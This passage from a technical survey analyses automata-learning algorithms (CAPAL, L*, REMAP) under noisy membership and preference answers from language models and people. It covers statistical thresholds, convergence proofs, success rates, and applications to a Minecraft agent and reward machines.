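2. Compare prefixes on m suffixes. Two prefixes count as the same state if their answers differ on a share of at most p0 + τ. The tolerance τ is √(ln(2/α)/(2m)), or a preset maximum if that is smaller.
3. Repair closedness. If an extension matches no chosen prefix, add it and all its prefixes to the chosen prefixes.
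4. Repair consistency with a discrimination tree. If the same letter takes two prefixes of one state to different states, find the node where the tree separates those two states. Put the letter in front of that node's suffix and add the result as a column.
5. Build the hypothesis. If all the stored counterexamples that end in a state have the same classification, that classification decides whether the state accepts. Otherwise the majority of the recorded answers for the state's prefixes decides.
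6. If the teacher returns a counterexample, store its correct classification and look for a wrong transition along the word. If there is one, add the suffix that exposes it. If there is none, record only the classification and wait to see whether the same word comes back.

The formula for τ comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and α is the accepted risk of separating two prefixes with the same residual. Each comparison uses all the suffixes that earlier repairs added and a sample from a pool of short suffixes, whose only purpose is to provide more evidence.

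The waiting rule in step 6 keeps the number of questions down. If the transitions are correct and only a state's classification is wrong, changing that classification is enough.

CAPAL also stores the result when it finds that two prefixes differ, but it repeats the comparison if the suffixes or the threshold change. A false difference can therefore disappear later, whereas in L# it is permanent.

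### The run with a wrong answer for a

Chen and colleagues trace CAPAL on the even-a language with a 10% error rate. One of the wrong answers is the 1 for the string `a`, the same error that made L* propose a one-state automaton, then a three-state one, and then loop.

In the first round, CAPAL appears to compare prefixes on eight suffixes, since all the reported shares are multiples of 1/8. The answers for ε and a differ on 3 of the 8 suffixes. This share, 0.375, exceeds the threshold p0 + τ = 0.3, so CAPAL adds a to the chosen prefixes. Every extension then matches ε or a, and the two-state hypothesis has the correct transitions. But CAPAL wrongly marks a's state as accepting, because the only recorded answer for a prefix in that state is the wrong 1.

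The teacher returns `a` as a counterexample. CAPAL stores the correct answer, 0, and finds no wrong transition. The state for `a` now rejects, which already makes the automaton correct. In the published trace, CAPAL also adds the suffix `a` at this point, although by its rule it should wait for a second occurrence. The teacher accepts the second hypothesis.

The share of 0.375 was unusually low. In the even-a language, ε and a differ on every suffix, so about 82% of the recorded answers, or six to seven out of eight, should differ. One reason for the low share may be that a single wrong answer can count twice. The word a is both ε followed by the suffix a and a followed by the suffix ε, so the wrong 1 makes ε and a agree in both columns.

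### The same test on the wrong answer for b

The wrong 0 for b caused L* to add a third state and then loop. Suppose CAPAL gets only this wrong answer, uses the suffixes ε, a, b, aa, ab, ba, bb and aaa, and has the same threshold of 0.3.

| Prefixes | Suffixes with different answers | Share | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| b and ε | ε, b | 0.25 | Same state |
| a and ε | All except b | 0.875 | Different states |
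| aa and ε | b | 0.125 | Same state |
| ab and a | None | 0 | Same state |

All four decisions and the first hypothesis are correct. The wrong answer stays in the table but has no effect. This protection requires answers for 26 different words, while L* needs only five when every answer is correct. A second wrong answer can defeat it. If the teacher also wrongly answers 1 for ba, the prefixes b and ε differ on four of the eight suffixes, and CAPAL wrongly separates them.

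The test overlooks genuine exceptions for the same reason it overlooks errors. One example is the language of all words over the single letter a except a itself, with CAPAL using the eight shortest suffixes and the same threshold. Even if every answer is correct, a and ε differ on only two suffixes, a share of 0.25, so CAPAL puts all prefixes into one state and proposes an automaton that accepts everything. The teacher returns a, and the stored 0 makes the only state rejecting. The next hypothesis therefore rejects every word, and CAPAL needs further counterexamples to find the three states.

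### How many suffixes a reliable comparison needs

For two prefixes with different residuals, the expected share lies above p0 by the gap d(1 − 2h)². Setting τ to half the gap leaves room for chance on both sides. This requires

m ≥ 2 ln(2/α) / (d(1 − 2h)²)²

suffixes. The risk of a false difference is then at most α, and so is the risk of missing a real one. With an error rate of 10% and α at 5%, the formula gives these numbers:

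| True difference d | Example, with long random suffixes | Expected share | Suffixes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε and a in the even-a language | 0.82 | 19 |
| 0.5 | ε and b when the number of b's must leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 | 0.50 | 73 |
| 0.125 | ε and b when words must begin with aaa | 0.26 | 1,153 |
| 0.05 | | 0.212 | 7,205 |

At d = 0.05, the learner has to distinguish an expected share of 21.2% from one of 18%. Hoeffding's inequality, which is conservative, gives 7,205 suffixes, and a normal approximation still gives about 2,400. The suffixes must all be different, because repeating one adds nothing when errors are persistent. Only 4,095 words over two letters have at most 11 letters, so a set of 7,205 suffixes would have to include some with at least 12. If longer words have higher error rates, these suffixes are also the least reliable.

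The published run used eight suffixes, far fewer than the smallest number in the table. With eight suffixes and α at 5%, the formula for τ gives 0.48, which would put the threshold at 0.66. CAPAL would then have treated ε and a as the same state. The formula gives a τ above 0.2 for any α, so the threshold of 0.3 must come from the preset maximum, unless CAPAL estimated the error rate at less than half its true value. The maximum lets CAPAL find differences with few suffixes, but the risk of a false difference can then exceed α. With independent errors at a rate of 10%, two prefixes with the same residual have about a 16% chance of differing on at least three of eight suffixes.

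### What the convergence proof covers

As with L*, any automaton the learner returns is correct if the equivalence answers are correct. The statistical test affects only whether the run ends and how many questions it takes.

To show that the run ends with high probability, Chen and colleagues track the number of pairs of target states that no added suffix separates yet, plus the number of misclassified hypothesis states. They argue that each counterexample lowers this total. But an added suffix that separates two states is only one of m suffixes in the comparison. With 100 suffixes, it raises the share of differing answers by about one percentage point, which may not be enough to cross the threshold. If it isn't, the total falls but the hypothesis still treats the two states as one. The proof sketch doesn't cover this case.

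The bound on the number of questions has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues treat m as a constant for a fixed gap, which makes the bound match that of L*. But the gap depends on the target language. The language of words that begin with k consecutive a's needs k + 2 states, and the prefixes ε and b differ on only about one long suffix in 2ᵏ. Each additional a adds one state and quadruples the number of suffixes needed. For k = 10, the automaton has 12 states, and the formula requires almost 19 million suffixes. Ron and Rubinfeld's standard of success is easier to meet here, because a learner that confuses the states reached by ε and b misclassifies only about one word in a thousand.

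Hoeffding's inequality also requires the comparisons on different suffixes to be independent. Independent errors on different words don't guarantee this, since one word can appear in two comparisons, as the word a did above. Jackson and colleagues show that a method designed for independent errors also works for persistent ones if its samples almost never contain the same input twice. Random draws from a very large set meet this condition, but CAPAL's pool consists of short suffixes, so repeats are common.

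Errors that follow a pattern are a bigger problem. Suppose a language model writes a program to answer queries about the even-a language, and the program rejects every word that begins with aa. It misclassifies one long random word in eight, so h is 12.5% and p0 is about 22%. The prefixes aa and ε have the same residual, but their recorded answers differ on about 37.5% of long random suffixes. The more suffixes CAPAL uses, the more likely it is to separate them. Each counterexample corrects only one of the infinitely many misclassified words.

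Chen and colleagues themselves describe the errors of language models as biased and dependent on the question. In the experiments in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, a learner without such a test similarly filtered out rare random errors but not structured ones.

### Success rates with a language model as teacher

In their experiments with membership answers from GPT-4o and correct equivalence answers, Chen and colleagues compared CAPAL with L*, TTT and LearnAnyway. The table gives the fraction of automata that each learner found exactly:

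| How the model answered | Error rate | L* | TTT | LearnAnyway | CAPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct true or false | 15.6% | 0.071 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.250 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 6.8% | 0.393 | 0.429 | 0.500 | 0.571 |
| Reasoning with a second check | 4.4% | 0.429 | 0.464 | 0.714 | 0.679 |
| Reasoning with selected examples | 4.7% | 0.536 | 0.571 | 0.714 | 0.821 |
| Program written once per language | 1.3% | 0.678 | 0.750 | 0.786 | 0.928 |

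A discrimination tree selects two example words with known classifications, one from the state that the new word seems to reach and one from a neighbouring state. From each state, it takes the word most similar to the new one. Similarity alone can mislead the model. If the language consists of the words that start with a, the stored word most similar to abbbbb may be bbbbbb, which is not in the language. The tree therefore adds the word a as a contrasting example.

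The reported sample size doesn't fit these results. Chen and colleagues describe a set of 200 automata with 2 to 50 states, but one fraction in the table is 0.107, which would be 21.4 automata out of 200. Every fraction in the table is a multiple of 1/28, apart from rounding, so the results probably come from 28 automata. If so, CAPAL learned 26 with program-based answers, LearnAnyway 22, TTT 21 and L* 19, while with direct answers CAPAL learned 7 and L* 2.

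Differences of this size are uncertain. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 77% to 99% for 26 successes out of 28, and about 59% to 92% for 22. Even if CAPAL learned every automaton that LearnAnyway did and four more, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.125. LearnAnyway was ahead by one automaton when the model checked its own reasoning. CAPAL's advantage over L* is more convincing because it appears with all five kinds of answers and is five to eight automata each time.

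CAPAL also needed fewer calls to the model in most cases. With step-by-step reasoning, it made about 31 calls per automaton on average, compared with 53 for LearnAnyway. With direct answers, the averages were 44 and 46. With so few calls, CAPAL can't have compared states using anything like the number of suffixes that the formula requires, since eight suffixes already take 26 words for the two-state even-a automaton. Its success in these runs must therefore owe a lot to correct counterexamples. The comparison with LearnAnyway also changes several parts of the learner at once, so it doesn't show how much the statistical test contributes.

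In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues simulated error rates from 0 to 20%, with counterexamples of up to ten letters. CAPAL needed fewer membership queries than LearnAnyway as the error rate rose. Above about 18%, a passive learner called RPNI-EDSM could need even fewer. It merges states using a fixed set of classified words.

### When the teacher misses counterexamples

Chen and colleagues tested CAPAL with membership error rates of 0 and 5% and a teacher that missed up to 10% of counterexamples. CAPAL typically still succeeded in 80 to 95% of runs, although the proof requires perfect equivalence answers. The number of questions hardly changed as the teacher missed more counterexamples, and the failures came from runs that stopped too early.

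The success rate depends on how many wrong hypotheses a run produces. If the teacher misses 10% of them, it has an 81% chance of catching both in a run with two, but a 35% chance of catching all of them in a run with ten. The measured rates therefore suggest that these runs needed only one or two corrections. Asking several times about each hypothesis would matter more for a larger automaton.

### CAPAL in a Minecraft agent

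In August 2026, the same researchers applied CAPAL in *CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026), which turns instructions such as "sleep at night" into automata that control an agent in the video game Minecraft. A word is a sequence of game events. The language model GPT-5.5 answers membership queries by judging whether a sequence fits the instruction, and CAPAL stores its first answer. The agent then follows the hypothesis automaton. If the outcome doesn't match the automaton's prediction, the sequence becomes a counterexample, and the counterexample's classification overrides the model's answer.

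CEDAR learns one automaton for a skill and another for a constraint, then combines them into an automaton that accepts only the sequences both accept. In one test, the agent had to find diamonds and sleep at night, and it did both in all five runs. Voyager and CodeAct, two agents that write program code, did both in none of their 20 runs, half of which included a runtime check on sleeping. With only five runs per condition, the 95% confidence interval for CEDAR's success rate is 48% to 100%. In another test, CEDAR needed 37 language model calls to reach the diamond stage, compared with 75 for Voyager, although CEDAR needed more at first (18 for collecting logs, compared with Voyager's 4).

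These comparisons show what an agent can do with a learned automaton, but not how well CAPAL handles wrong answers, because the other agents don't learn automata. In a more relevant test, Chen and colleagues introduced faults into correct skill automata and checked whether running them in the game produced counterexamples that exposed the faults. This worked 93.6% of the time on average over 16 kinds of items, but only 49% of the time for emerald ore. Even four independent attempts would miss a fault in the emerald automaton about 7% of the time. Most of the agent's counterexamples had fewer than seven events, and faults that appear only after a long sequence were harder to find.

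For constraints, a person can also supply counterexamples. One of the researchers provided eight for "sleep at night", five for mining only at night and four for staying in a particular forest. The researchers write that the comparisons with the code-writing agents used no human counterexamples, so it is unclear how CEDAR obtained the sleep automaton for that test. A person's mistake is more serious than the model's, because CAPAL trusts every counterexample over the stored membership answers. If the person and the model misinterpret an ambiguous instruction in the same way, their answers won't conflict, and CAPAL can learn an automaton for the wrong constraint.

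## When a person answers by comparing two trajectories

In the Minecraft experiments with CAPAL, a language model answered the membership queries and people supplied some of the counterexamples. A person could also answer the membership queries. But according to *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023), people are relatively bad at labelling single examples. The paper cites studies in which people were less prone to mistakes when they compared two examples, though a comparison carries less information than a label. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated trajectories, the sequences of situations and actions of a simulated robot. They often gave different ratings to trajectories that earned about the same true reward.

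### Reward machines

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by collecting rewards. An ordinary reward depends only on the current situation and the latest action. A reward machine is an automaton that reads events and outputs a reward after each one, so the reward can also depend on earlier events. For example, a robot might have to bring paper to a desk without hitting an obstacle. It earns a reward at the desk only if it has the paper and has hit nothing on the way, and the automaton's states keep track of both conditions.

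*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) says that writing a reward machine by hand can be "a daunting task". *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) replaces the membership query with a preference query. The learner shows the teacher two words, each describing a trajectory, and asks which is better or whether they are equally good.

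### A table of unknown values

Their algorithm, REMAP, is a version of L* for automata that attach an output to each state. The learner knows the possible outputs in advance but not which word gets which. It works as follows:

1. Give each word in the observation table an unknown value, and ask for comparisons until all the words are in order.
2. Merge the unknowns of words that the teacher calls equal.
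3. Repair closedness and consistency as in L*, comparing unknowns instead of 0s and 1s.
4. Let a constraint solver choose an output for each remaining unknown that fits all the comparisons.
5. Ask the equivalence query. A counterexample comes with its correct value, which the learner assigns to every word in the same group.

On the even-a language, the teacher prefers words in the language to words outside it, so it ranks ε above a and calls ε and b equal. The learner then assigns one unknown, u, to ε and b and another, v, to a, with u > v. The row of a differs from the row of ε, so a becomes a chosen prefix, just as in L*. Once the learner has also placed aa and ab, the solver has only one solution, u = 1 and v = 0. If the teacher had called all the words equal, the solver would have had to guess their common value and wait for a counterexample if the guess was wrong.

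With correct answers, REMAP finds the smallest correct automaton after at most n + r − 1 equivalence queries, where n is its number of states and r is the number of possible outputs. Each counterexample leads to a new state or settles the value of one more unknown. The number of comparisons is also polynomial, because the learner sorts the words with quicksort. In the experiments with exact equivalence queries, the number of comparisons grew roughly as 0.21 · N · ln N for N different words. That is about 1,460 comparisons for 1,000 words, where L* would need 1,000 membership queries. At this size, comparisons produce fewer wrong answers than labels only if their error rate is below about two thirds that of labels.

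Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on 14 tasks in two simulated grid worlds. It always learned the correct machine when it had exact equivalence queries. A program answered every comparison from the correct machine, so the tests involved no people and no wrong answers. The guarantee also requires the correct value for each counterexample, so a human teacher would still have to assign a number to some trajectories, which comparisons were meant to avoid.

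### A false "equal"

Suppose the teacher wrongly calls ε and a equal in the even-a language and correctly calls ε and b equal. All three words then share one unknown, u, so the table is closed and consistent, and REMAP proposes a one-state automaton. It misses the second state because of the false "equal", just as L* did because of the wrong membership answer 1 for a.

Suppose the solver guesses u = 1, so the hypothesis accepts everything. The teacher returns the counterexample a with the value 0, and REMAP sets u to 0 for all three words. It must also place aa and ab. If the teacher correctly calls aa equal to ε and ranks ab below ε, ab needs a value below 0, so the solver finds no solution. L* looped forever after the corresponding error. Here the contradiction appears at the next hypothesis, but REMAP has no rule for handling it. Hsiung and colleagues guarantee a solution only for consistent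 preferences and leave inconsistent ones to future work.

A false "equal" can also merge groups that the learner has already separated. Suppose the unknowns u and v each stand for many words, with u above v, and a new word belongs with u. If the teacher calls the new word equal to one word from each group, u and v merge and the constraint becomes "u above u", which is impossible. If the learner compares the new word only with a word from v and the teacher calls them equal, the learner puts the new word in the wrong group. This has the same effect as a wrong membership answer about that word, and nothing contradicts it.

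### A false preference

In the language of words whose number of *b*'s leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, the words ε, *a* and *b* all have the value 0. If the teacher wrongly ranks *a* above ε, the learner assigns a separate unknown to *a* and makes it a chosen prefix. This creates a spurious difference, just as a wrong membership answer of 1 for *a* would.

The list of possible outputs sometimes exposes such an error. In the even-a language, suppose the teacher ranks ε above b, although the two have equal values, and correctly ranks b above a. These answers require three different values for ε, b and a, but only 0 and 1 are available, so the solver finds no solution. With three possible rewards, the solver could satisfy the same answers, and they would not reveal the error.

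### What a cycle reveals

Consider a robot that should deliver coffee and mail. In trajectory x it delivers both and earns 2, in y it delivers only the coffee and earns 1, and in z it delivers nothing and earns 0. The teacher correctly ranks x above y and y above z, but wrongly ranks z above x. No assignment of rewards satisfies all three answers, because x would have to be worth more than itself.

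The cycle proves that at least one answer is wrong but doesn't show which. Reversing any one of the three leaves a possible order:

| Answer reversed | Resulting order, best first |
|---|---|
| z above x | x, y, z (correct) |
| x above y | y, z, x |
| y above z | z, x, y |

The learner can identify a wrong answer by making more comparisons. Suppose it compares every pair of words and only the answer for x and y is wrong. The answers for a third word z then contradict that answer exactly when z's true value lies between those of x and y or equals one of them. Two such words are enough to locate the error, because the answer for x and y is the only one involved in both contradictions. If no third word has a value in that range, the wrong answer causes no contradiction and the learner can't detect it.

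In the five-word table for the even-a language, every word has the value 0 or 1. If the teacher wrongly calls ε and a equal, their comparisons with each of the other three words contradict that answer, so comparing all ten pairs is enough to find and correct it. For 1,000 words, comparing every pair takes 499,500 comparisons. Hsiung and colleagues also describe this method, but they call it inefficient and use sorting instead.

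Sorting saves questions by skipping comparisons whose results seem to follow from earlier answers, and those are the comparisons that could reveal an error. Quicksort picks one word at random as the pivot and compares the others with it. It never compares a word above the pivot with a word below it. In the coffee example, the teacher would rank z above x if asked, but the learner never sees the cycle:

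| Pivot | Answers the learner receives | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| y | x above y, y above z | x, y, z (correct) |
| x | x above y, z above x (wrong) | z, x, y |
| z | y above z, z above x (wrong) | y, z, x |

The possible rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so each order of the three trajectories allows only one assignment. In the last two rows, all three trajectories get the wrong reward, whereas one wrong label would have affected only one trajectory.

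A reliable counterexample can help, depending on which one the teacher returns. If the order is z, x, y and the teacher returns z with its correct value 0, the learner can tell that "z above x" is wrong, because no reward is lower than 0. If the teacher instead returns y with its correct value 1, x and z would need two different rewards above 1, but only one exists, so either "x above y" or "z above x" could be the mistake.

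### Dropping the answers that contradict each other

Shah and colleagues built a learner that combines membership and preference queries and uses a constraint solver to look for the smallest automaton that fits all the answers. If no automaton fits, the solver can return a group of constraints that contradict one another. The learner then drops the answers behind those constraints and continues. In the coffee example, it would discard two correct answers along with the wrong one. Alternatively, the learner can alert the user, who corrects the mistake.

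This learner also draws weaker conclusions from each preference. If the teacher prefers one word to another, the learner concludes only that it can't reject the preferred word and accept the other. A teacher who wrongly ranks ε above b in the even-a language does no harm, because both words belong to the language, but ranking a above ε contradicts the correct automaton, which accepts ε and rejects a. The teacher may also say that two words are incomparable, which adds no constraint and so can't mislead the learner.

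To test the rule, Shah and colleagues flipped some of a simulated teacher's answers. The learner needed more queries as the error rate rose, because it kept discarding answers and had to gather the information again. The learner keeps a wrong answer that contradicts nothing, so they suggest asking redundant questions at the end to catch such errors.

Their other experiments show how many comparisons it can take to replace labels. They set the cost of a membership query at eight times the cost of a comparison and compared the result with a learner that made no comparisons. The targets here are two standard test languages:

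| Target | Membership queries without comparisons | Membership queries with comparisons | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita language 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 |
| Tomita language 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 |

For language 4, about 84 comparisons replace ten labels, which reduces the expected number of wrong answers only if the error rate for comparisons is below about 12% of the rate for labels. For language 5, the threshold is about 79%. Whether comparisons make a run more reliable therefore depends on the target as well as the person.

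### How reliably people answer

Angluin and colleagues blame the failure of the handwritten-digit experiment that Lang and Baum reported in 1992 on people's inconsistent labels. They add that, according to cognitive psychology, people are typically inconsistent about exactly where the boundary of a concept lies.

*Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) quotes the original paper and describes a different procedure. Lang and Baum expected people to make mistakes if they had to label one image after another, so they let each person scan through a range of images with the mouse and click on one that seemed at the edge of recognisability. The program used these clicks to place a linear boundary between two digits. Three methods that learned from additional labelled examples did better than this procedure, as did placing the boundary halfway between one example of each digit with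 no help from a person. Only a randomly oriented boundary through the midpoint did worse.

On this account, the experiment shows that people are bad at pointing to a boundary, but it gives no error rate for yes-or-no answers. Bary objects to the common conclusion that membership queries are useless in practice, arguing that the task was unintuitive and that other questions might suit people better. A footnote in *Learning and Verifying Quantified Boolean Queries by Example* (2013) cites later work in which well-constructed membership questions improved character recognition.

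Comparisons have a similar weakness when two trajectories are nearly equally good. A person who can't see small differences might call x and y equal and y and z equal, yet rank x above z. No assignment of rewards fits all three answers, even though each is sincere. REMAP requires equality to be transitive, but human judgements of near-equality may not be.

Other disagreements with the true reward may reflect a real preference. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared short segments of robot behaviour, with the true score displayed above each one. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the lower-scoring segment because the other looked clumsy or indirect. Majority voting would only confirm such answers. Asking the same person again also has a drawback. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018), which applies the 1997 error models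 to questions about a user's preferences, warns that repeated queries are likely to annoy the user. It also considers users who are already annoyed and give wrong answers on purpose.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have learned automata or reward machines from people's answers and measured how often those answers were wrong. Shehab and colleagues infer reward machines from trajectories and information about how an agent acts, without human answers. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) deals with noisy records of events. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that human errors can be measured. Ten experts compared trajectories, and the researchers counted their mistakes against the true reward. That study trained a reward model rather than an automaton, so it doesn't show how many extra states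 such mistakes would cause.
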